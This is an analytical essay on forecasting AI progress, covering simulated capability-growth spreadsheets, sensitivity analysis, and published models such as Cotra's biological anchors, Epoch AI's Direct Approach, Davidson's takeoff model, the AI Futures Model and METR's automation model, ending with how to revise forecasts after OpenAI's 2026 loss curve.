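Before interaction, the mean gain is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.303, or about 0.45 units a year. No row of the table has a gain near that mean, because the outcomes form two clusters, one at 0.55 and the other between 0.25 and 0.37. Interaction moves the clusters further apart.

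One doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can handle, takes about 0.19 units. The horizon therefore doubles every four months at 0.55 units a year and every seven or eight months at 0.30. Someone planning around the mean would expect a doubling every five months, a pace to which the model assigns no probability. It is better to report both clusters with their probabilities, and to give the mean only to people who need an average, such as an insurer covering many independent risks.

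### Drawing the inputs together

Three values of k and a yes-or-no question about compute are crude. A proper version gives each input a continuous distribution where possible and simulates thousands of futures, one per spreadsheet row:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| A. Measured trend | Bell curve, mean 0.55, standard deviation 0.056 |
| B. Return to compute, k | Bell curve, mean 0.164, standard deviation 0.029 |
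| C. Software's gain, m | A − 1.504 × B |
| D. Dependence on compute, φ | 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25% |
| E. Future compute growth, ln(G) | 1.504 with probability 60%, otherwise 0 |
| F. Yearly gain | B × E + C × (1 − D + D × E/1.504) |

The distribution for k has the same mean and spread as the three weighted values. The fade in data is left out because it begins only in the second year.

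Ten thousand rows are plenty, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the same number. The mean is 0.39, with a sampling error of about 0.002, and the median is 0.50. About a tenth of the rows are above 0.60, another tenth are exactly 0, and only 4% are within 0.05 of the mean.

Column C, the most important part of the design, calculates software's gain from the trend and k, so a row with a high k gets a low m. Drawing k and software progress separately would produce some rows that combine a k of 0.20 with software progress of 22×, which gives 0.92 units a year, and others that combine 0.12 with 3.5×, which gives 0.33. Each of these four values comes from a pair that fits the trend, but the new pairs miss it badly. With the weights above, separate draws would give the continued-trend forecast a standard deviation of 0.15, nearly three times the uncertainty in the trend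 itself.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that uncertainty about each growth factor compounds into greater uncertainty about the overall rate. This is true when forecasters estimate the factors separately, but not when they divide a known total into factors.

Correlations in the future can have the opposite effect. If compute slows, software will probably slow with it, and the two losses add up. Column D creates that link. The standard deviation of the yearly gain is 0.14 with φ set to 0 in every row, and 0.21 with φ drawn as in the table. A simulation that treats future compute and software as independent will therefore produce too narrow a forecast, even if it overstates the uncertainty about the past.

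### Predictive checks

A prior predictive check simulates outcomes from the priors alone so that the forecaster can judge whether they are believable. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is useful, using a model of yes-or-no outcomes in which every coefficient has the same modest bell-curve prior. With two predictors, the proportion of yes outcomes varied widely across the simulated datasets. With fifteen, most datasets were nearly all yes or nearly all no, a strong prediction that nobody had intended. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from beliefs about outcomes and deriving a joint prior for the parameters, as in column C.

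The check also reveals a fault in the spreadsheet. With the trend at 0.55, the prior for k implies a 90% range for software progress of about 3× to 25× a year, which is narrower than the previous section's 80% range of 2.5× to 28×. A forecaster who believes the wider range should widen the prior for k or justify the narrower one.

A posterior predictive check compares the fitted model's predictions with data, ideally data the model hasn't used, such as scores from 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. Fifteen months at 0.55 units a year adds about 16 points, so the model predicts 166 for November 2026 if compute keeps growing. Uncertainty in the trend's slope contributes a standard deviation of 1.7 points to that prediction, and scatter and measurement error might contribute 2 each, for a combined standard deviation of 3.3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 2.3 standard deviations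 above the prediction. Under the model, a score at least that high has a probability of about 1%.

Bogaart and colleagues likewise say the score was higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. But a failed check doesn't show which input was wrong, because faster growth in compute, faster software progress or a flaw at the upper end of the scale could each have caused the miss.

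### Which input matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the forecast. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) describes a convenient method, in which the forecaster raises the prior to a power such as 2 or 0.5 and checks how far the posterior moves. If the prior is a bell curve, a power of 2 strengthens it by dividing its standard deviation by 1.41, and a power of 0.5 weakens it by multiplying the standard deviation by the same factor.

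Strengthening or weakening the prior for k in this way leaves the standard deviation of the continued-growth forecast at 0.056. But the standard deviation of software's gain falls from 0.071 to 0.064 with the stronger prior and rises to 0.083 with the weaker one. Raising the likelihood to the power 2 instead, as if the trend data were twice as informative, reduces the standard deviation of the continued-growth forecast to 0.040. The trend data therefore determine that forecast, while the prior has a lot of influence on the forecast for a stop.

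Variance accounting puts the inputs on a common scale. An input's first-order Sobol' index is the variance of the average forecast across that input's possible values, divided by the total variance. It is the share of the uncertainty that comes from that input alone. For the spreadsheet, the shares are:

| Input | All rows | Rows where compute stops |
|---|---|---|
| Whether compute keeps growing | 84% | – |
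| Dependence on compute, φ | 4% | 86% |
| Measured trend | 4% | 6% |
| Return to compute, k | under 1% | 3% |
| Interactions between inputs | 7% | 5% |

The future of compute is the largest source of uncertainty in this forecast. Once compute has stopped growing, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about φ, which measures how much software progress depends on growing compute. Much of the literature tries to determine how fast software improves, which is k in this model, but a decent estimate of φ would improve this forecast far more.

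The ranking depends on how severe the slowdown is. If the slowdown scenario has 2.5-fold growth instead of a stop, and φ is 0, the measured trend accounts for 57% of the variance and the future of compute for 41%. The 84% comes largely from giving a drastic scenario a 40% probability.

These shares are meaningful because the spreadsheet draws columns A, B, D and E independently. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, explain that Sobol' indices are hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated. They recommend Shapley effects, which apply to variance the same averaging that Shapley values apply to past progress. For a total X₁ + X₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance credited to X₁ is

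σ₁² × (1 − ρ²/2) + ρ × σ₁ × σ₂ + σ₂² × ρ²/2

Suppose a forecaster's estimates of the future yearly contributions of compute and software have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15, with a correlation of 0.5. The total variance is 0.0475, of which the formula assigns 40% to compute and 60% to software. The first-order Sobol' indices are 64% and 84%, which add up to 148% because both include all of the shared variance.

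Shapley effects always add up to 100%, but an input that doesn't appear in the equation can have a share of that total if it is correlated with one that does. In a forecast of AI progress, investor confidence would probably have a substantial share for this reason. If an input's Shapley effect is near zero, the forecaster can still fix that input at a single value and lose very little.

### The published study of a compute slowdown

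The best-known forecast of this kind, by Whitfill and colleagues, corresponds to the φ = 1 column. They start from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In this equation, β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets the returns to running more experiments. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

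future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

The growth rates here are logarithmic. The formula contains neither k nor the rate of software progress, for the same reason that k drops out of the worked model when φ is 1. To use it, they needed only OpenAI's reported spending projections up to 2030 and its past research compute, which they reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data.

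Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of the theory, that log time horizon should rise linearly with log compute, at the same slope whatever the algorithms. Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within groups, and 95% after they corrected for small models that had trained on more text than was efficient. They don't consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

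Their slope of 0.454 converts to a k of about 0.12 using Ho and colleagues' line from capability to time horizon. This matches the Llama 3.1 value in the worked model, as expected, because Llama 3.1 is one of their two families. The worked model pairs that k with software progress of 22× a year, while they estimate roughly 3.5×, with an interval of about 2× to 37×. The estimates differ mainly because time horizons doubled every seven months in the record they used, while a trend of 0.55 units a year implies a doubling every four months.

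Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays for more distant milestones, which follows from arithmetic. Suppose progress falls to half its pace after three years. A milestone that was four years away is then delayed by one year, and one that was seven years away is delayed by four. Month-long tasks are further off at 80% reliability than at 50%, so their delay is seven years at 80% and four at 50%. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

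A complete stop is harder to represent. The worked model's gain of 0 for φ = 1 applies only in the long run, because the second equation still allows progress at a declining rate when E is constant. If β is 1 and algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year, their growth rate would fall to 44% of its old level after one year and 21% after three.

The assumption that only compute limits research also matters. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the second equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, their constants imply that compute drives 61% of algorithmic progress and staff the rest, so φ is about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the worked model. But if AI agents made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, φ would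 fall to about 0.24 in the same equation, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow software progress much less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, takes an intermediate view. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat, that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown, and that AI research will be substantially automated once horizons reach tens of hours.

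Existing data constrain the value of φ only weakly. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found only seven systems with both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. In its audit, no closed model released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

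## Published forecasting models that join the drivers

The spreadsheet in the worked forecast gives a yearly gain in capability. Most published models give a date instead, the year in which AI reaches some milestone, such as doing all of an AI company's coding. To find it, forecasters estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires and how soon developers will have that much:

years to wait = log(required effective compute / current effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

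The growth factor combines the drivers, usually by multiplying them. The requirement is harder to estimate because no system has reached the milestone yet, and the models differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Biological anchors

Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), based the requirement on the human brain. The milestone was a "transformative" model, one whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. The brain proves that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, but there are several ways to count how much went into "training" it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the six that Cotra used, all in FLOP with the algorithms of 2020:

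| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | As above for a brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
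| Long-horizon network | The same, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

Three trends then determined when a developer could afford the required computation. Better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

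Most of the uncertainty in that forecast came from Cotra's judgement about the anchors. The forecast had no likelihood function, but Cotra used some evidence informally. For example, the raw calculation for the lifetime anchor gives about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra raised it partly because such a low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had a good chance of being transformative.

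According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach. Precision weighting came up in the online discussion of that review as a way to combine distributions. It would have been a mistake here because the anchors are rival answers, not repeated measurements of one quantity, and it would have merged them into a narrow peak that few of them support.

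Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly on algorithmic progress, not on the anchors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led Cotra to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

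GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. By the formula at the start of this section, effective compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor in about 2041 at 3.6-fold annual growth, and in about 2031 at 10.7-fold. The evolution anchor is 3 million times higher, but at the faster rate it is reached only six years later. An error in the requirement has less effect because it enters the forecast once, on a log scale, while the growth rate applies every year.

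Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mostly from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a benchmark but not on a transformative task that no one has yet trained a model to do. The reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment made the estimate less accurate. Cotra also warned that this component had the least research behind it and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well", but didn't widen the forecast to account for this. Marius Hobbhahn, whose critique Astral Codex Ten quotes, objected that the model used single values instead of distributions for core inputs such as algorithmic efficiency.

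Cotra's report assumed that the data a model needs grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. After the Chinchilla results, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) also changed this to linear growth, so a model with 1,000 times more parameters needs 1,000 times more data instead of about 250 times more.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses a scaling law to estimate the training compute needed for a model that can write something like a scientific paper that a human judge can't reliably tell from an expert's.

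The removable part of the loss, L − E, also measures how easy the model is to detect. An ideal judge reading human text gains, on average, L − E units of log-odds per token in favour of a human author. To go from even odds to 10 to 1, the judge needs about 2.3 units (ln 10). For Chinchilla, L − E is 0.157, so this takes about 15 tokens. Epoch AI estimated from an internal poll that human judges need about 53 times as many, or about 780.

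The middle of Epoch AI's range for the length of text over which the model must be indistinguishable from a human is about 21,000 tokens. L − E would therefore have to fall to 53 × 2.3 / 21,000, or 0.0058. With the scaling-law constants that Epoch AI used, the minimum compute needed to reach that value is about 10^34 FLOP. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated by correcting the fitting error in the Chinchilla paper, it is about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much.

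Epoch AI calls its compute requirement a soft upper bound, because imitating human text token by token may be an inefficient way to automate reasoning. To allow for this, it moved the whole distribution two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, which turns a requirement of 10^32 FLOP into 10^30.

Unlike Cotra's model, this one also formally conditions on the fact that training runs of up to about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Epoch AI treated its arrival as a random event that becomes more likely as the largest runs grow, and updated on eight years in which those runs were at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. If the compute requirement were very low, eleven years without transformative AI would be surprising, so the update makes low requirements less probable. It doesn't help distinguish a requirement of 10^30 FLOP from one of 10^35, because transformative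 AI would not be expected yet in either case.

The model simulates everything else from trends and internal polls. For example, it estimates software progress by multiplying the rate measured for image recognition by a polled guess at how far that rate carries over to transformative models. The simulation gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median arrival year of 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI did not present this as its overall view.

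The published specification's central values for software progress come to about 2.3× a year, below most later estimates for language models. Epoch AI kept changing the model after publication because it reread the code and assumptions, not because it had new evidence about AI. It replaced a poll on software progress with a measured rate, fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations, and stopped conditioning the displayed dates on transformative AI arriving this century.

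### Davidson's compute-centric model

In both of those models, AI has no effect on the speed of AI research. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) adds that effect. Its compute requirement is similar to Cotra's, with a median of 10^36 FLOP under 2020 algorithms, but software and hardware improve at a rate that depends on research spending and on how much of the research AI can do.

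Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) needs a ten-thousandth as much effective compute as AI that can do all of them, and interpolated between those two points. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more research tasks, which makes effective compute rise faster. Davidson estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research speeds it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. In simulations, this feedback cuts the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

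The probabilities again came from running judgements through a simulation. Davidson's preferred settings gave full automation around 2040. Davidson put a 50% chance on automation going from 20% to 100% in less than three years, but described these probabilities as still in flux.

*Takeoff speeds update* (2025) reran the model with two changes. The first used Epoch AI's data to raise the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, which alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The second was an estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's interpolation, this estimate lowers the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, which alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the date was late 2028.

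The larger of the two shifts has weaker support. People measure growth in effective compute, but the 2.5% figure is hard to ground empirically, according to the update, which uses figures of up to 10% in its scenarios.

### How the AI Futures Model builds effective compute

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed model in current use. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Effective compute is again training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. S grows by much the same equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, but with research effort in place of experimental compute.

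METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) defines research effort as the rate at which a company can run experiments multiplied by its research taste (its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Experiments take compute and coding labour, which the model treats as weak complements, with a ρ of about −0.15 in the constant-elasticity formula.

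People and AI both supply coding labour, and AI can do more of the coding tasks as effective compute rises. This creates a feedback loop in which more effective compute brings more coding labour, more experiments and faster growth in S. The model takes future growth in chips and staff from its authors' own forecasts. It has no equation for better data because its authors assume that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, suspects that this assumption makes the forecast dates somewhat too early.

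The August 2026 version of the model also simulates the leading company's training run. A new algorithm has no effect until the company has trained a model with it, so very fast takeoffs became less likely.

### Tying a milestone to effective compute

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model originally estimated the effective compute needed for this milestone by extending the past relationship between time horizon and effective compute to the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

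Nobody knows what horizon is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, wondered in December 2025 whether it was one month or 100 years. It's also unclear whether each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the one before, which would make the growth superexponential. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, AI Futures Project found that plain exponential growth put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than with his superexponential setting. Exponential growth at the more recent pace, a doubling about every four months, gave 2030. METR reports that changing only the parameter for superexponential growth can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

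Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two more anchors. The one they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They also published a simple version that extrapolates uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1× means no speedup at all:

time to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

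Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months, and 20× for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2× | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4× | September 2027 |
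| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32× | September 2028 |

All of these alternatives have some support. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04× and 1.2×, though METR thinks that is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's internal surveys showed average uplift rising from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which means the gain above 1× doubled every two months. The authors lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in use by then, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The figure of 32× is the full model's median. Even so, the dates span less than two years, a much smaller range than the superexponential parameter produces.

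The full model instead uses today's uplift and its doubling time to set the free parameters in the part that describes how AI takes over coding tasks. Those parameters determine the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The doubling time also shrinks as that milestone approaches, partly because AI speeds up its own development.

The remaining anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* models the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, fitted to the index's current value of 161 and its rise of 15 points a year. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The authors expect this growth to slow, so their medians for current revenue growth are 5- to 7-fold a year. They also guess the revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder.

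That guess has a moderate effect on the date. In December 2025, AI Futures Project extrapolated revenue from $20 billion at 4.1-fold growth a year and found that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is comparable to the world economy. A threshold of $10 trillion would bring the date forward by 1.6 years. The greater weakness is that revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers.

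### What the anchors agree on

Each author weights the three anchors, and the model mixes their forecasts in those proportions. The authors then adjust the result for whatever they think it leaves out. These were their final dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026, on the condition that nothing holds progress back except technical limits:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
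|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

(AI Futures Project revised its forecast again in November 2026.)

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that the three anchors gave such similar dates, and the agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three anchors use the same forecast of effective compute, and an error in that forecast would move their dates together. The same person also chose the settings for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing the settings. The studies of software progress were correlated in a similar way, so their four estimates provided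 little more evidence than one.

The authors fit the model to a few current values, such as an uplift of 2×, and choose the distributions that represent their doubt about those values. New measurements change the forecast only when an author changes a setting, so this is not conditioning in the strict sense either. The three forecasters have the same equations and the same evidence, yet their medians are more than two years apart and the ends of their intervals are 40 years apart. Nearly all of these differences come from judgement, including judgement about the model's faults. For example, Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he cut it to 60% because the model seemed too confident.

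### Would plain extrapolation do as well?

The main criticism of models like these is that they hide judgement in many parameters. The AI Futures Model has 33, and AI Futures Project admits that only some have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. A reader who disagrees with the final date may not be able to tell which guess led to it.

The model's own history supports the critics. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted date for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder moved from January 2027 in the group's earlier model to December 2031 in the December 2025 version. About two of those five years came from predicting a smaller speedup from AI before the milestone. The earlier model contained a bug and ignored diminishing returns to software research, an assumption its authors hadn't realised they were making. The authors report that improving the model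 changed their views more than the new evidence did.

METR responded to this complexity with a model that has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build. It keeps the equation for software but drops time horizons and research taste. The share of AI research that AI can do, f, follows a logistic curve:

f = σ(v × (ln(effective compute) − ln(E_half)))

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the research, and v sets how fast automation spreads as effective compute rises. In most simulations, f reaches 99% in the early to mid-2030s, with a median of late 2032.

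Eight parameters still leave plenty of room for judgement. METR's range for 1/v, based on "educated guesses", is 1.5 to 4.2. Across that range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 1,000 and 240 million times more effective compute. At METR's starting rates of 5× a year for software and 2.6× for compute, that's between 2.7 and 7.5 years, before any speedup from automation. The smaller model makes this uncertainty easy to see. METR also concludes that the larger model's findings are fairly robust to simplification. Supporters of either model can cite this, because the extra parameters seem to add little to the forecast date, but removing them doesn't overturn it.

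AI Futures Project argues against dropping the drivers and extending the trend in time horizon, uplift or revenue by calendar date, because growth in chips, investment and staff may weaken, which would slow the trend, while AI that does AI research would speed it up. An extrapolation by date has no input for either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that the model now simulates training runs, so the project can use it to estimate the effects of a policy that cut the compute available for AI development.

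This reply identifies the right question, but the answer is only as reliable as the parameters used to produce it. In the AI Futures Model, ρ and the returns to experiments play much the same role as φ in the worked forecast, and their values also come largely from judgement. Plain extrapolation is easier to check and probably no worse while the trends continue. A driver-based forecast of a slowdown is best read as a consequence of stated assumptions.

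No one seems to have published a direct comparison of the two approaches' accuracy on the same milestones. METR thinks that even testing its own model on past data is probably not feasible, because the model's main effect is AI doing AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. The closest thing to a comparison is the small test by Pimpale and colleagues, in which forecasts from release date did about as well as forecasts from compute, but it involved no feedback and no slowdown. AI Futures Project thinks compute-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, citing Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001. But 2028 has not arrived, and a few forecasts remembered because they look good are weak evidence for a method. The most informative test would come from a period in which compute growth slowed while software kept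 improving, because the two approaches would then give clearly different predictions.

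## Revising the forecast when progress leaves the trend

Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points more on the capability index than the worked model predicts for November 2026. After a miss like that, a forecaster has to decide whether the trend has changed or one model simply landed well above it. Ho and colleagues used a breakpoint test, which compares a straight line with a line that can bend once:

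capability = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c afterwards. In the best fit to the frontier record up to late 2025, τ falls around spring 2024, and the slope rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year.

The apparent doubling of the pace could be noise. When Ho and colleagues ran the test on simulated histories in which the pace never changed, it still showed a change in 38% of them. This can happen because the date of the bend isn't fixed in advance, and one of the many possible dates may happen to fit the noise.

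### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule turns the false-alarm rate into a probability that the change was real. The forecaster also needs a prior, P, and a detection rate, R, which is the chance that the test would notice a real change of this size. With F for the false-alarm rate,

posterior = P × R / (P × R + (1 − P) × F)

If the prior is 30% and the detection rate is 80%, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.266), or 47%. Other assumptions give:

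| Prior chance of a change | Detects 60% of real changes | Detects 80% | Detects all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 23% |
| 30% | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| 50% | 61% | 68% | 72% |

With a 38% false-alarm rate, even a test that never missed a real change would multiply the odds of a change by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. A stricter test can be more informative even though it misses more real changes. If it detected 40% of them and gave false alarms 5% of the time, an alarm would multiply the odds by eight and raise a 30% prior to 77%. Rerunning the test after every release reduces this benefit, because ten independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

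In this case the alarm was probably right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several trend shapes on four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three of them, around the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task. If so, a particular method caused the acceleration, and progress sped up most on the tasks where developers applied it.

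A new trend also takes time to measure. Suppose that n frontier models appear each year and scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of σ. After T years, the standard error of the new slope is roughly

σ × √(12 / (n × T³))

This assumes that the level may have jumped as well as the slope. If the new line has to start where the old one ended, the standard error is half as large. With eight models a year and the worked forecast's errors, which combine to 2.8 points, the formula gives:

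| Time since the possible break | Standard error if the level may jump | Standard error if it may not |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.8 points a year | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If a one-off jump is possible, a doubling from 14 points a year to 28 differs from the old trend by only 1.4 standard errors after six months, but by four after a year. Until then, the forecast should be a weighted mixture of the old and new trends.

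### The fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which showed a sudden change of slope, more obvious than the one Ho and colleagues had tested. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

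The ratio is large partly because progress was slow in the earlier period. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 is about as large as the total fall the old slope implies between 2022 and early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. One of the 2026 models reached about 0.76, so the average fall over the whole period was roughly 0.06 a year. The new pace is between two and three times that average, which is still fast but well below the sevenfold ratio.

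The stall suggests an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. That seems right, because a backlog would produce a steep fall without any lasting change in the rate of discovery. The slope would become gentler once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

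Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, fits this reading fairly well. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was comparatively flat. The two companies used different test data, so a forecaster can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels. If OpenAI's stall explains most of the contrast, the part that both curves share is the better guide to how fast the industry's pretraining is improving.

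Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a matching change in slope in early 2026. Three METR researchers proposed a possible explanation on 5 December: models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. Models can write as much as they need when scored on either index, so progress in this skill can raise scores while the loss hardly moves. OpenAI's models might have gained mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining since then, which would have kept the total pace steady. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic similarly improved capability greatly but barely changed the loss.

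This is a reason not to multiply the trend in a capability forecast by seven, or even by two. Pretraining is only one source of gains, so a forecaster who sees it speed up needs to check whether another source has slowed.

### What each explanation predicts

The loss could have fallen faster because of more training compute, better algorithms, better data, or training data that happened to resemble the test more closely. AI-assisted research could also have contributed indirectly, by helping people find better algorithms and data sooner.

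| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | New models lie on the old curve of loss against compute | Lower loss at the same compute |
| Better algorithms | Lower loss at the same compute and on the same dataset | The old training code does equally well on the new dataset |
| Better data | The old training code also improves with the new dataset | No gain from the new dataset alone |
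| More similar data | Loss falls much more on code than on other text | Equal falls on text unlike the training data |
| Backlog of research and compute | A steep fall, then a return to a slower pace | The fast pace continues for several generations of models |
| AI-assisted research | Faster discovery wherever researchers use strong agents, starting after the agents became useful | The same speedup in teams that hardly use them |

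OpenAI could separate the hypotheses about compute, algorithms and data by publishing the training compute of each base model and by training small models with each combination of old and new training code and data. Without those figures, no one can convert a fall of 0.156 into a compute-equivalent gain. The refitted Chinchilla constants don't help, because they describe ordinary text, and code is much easier to predict.

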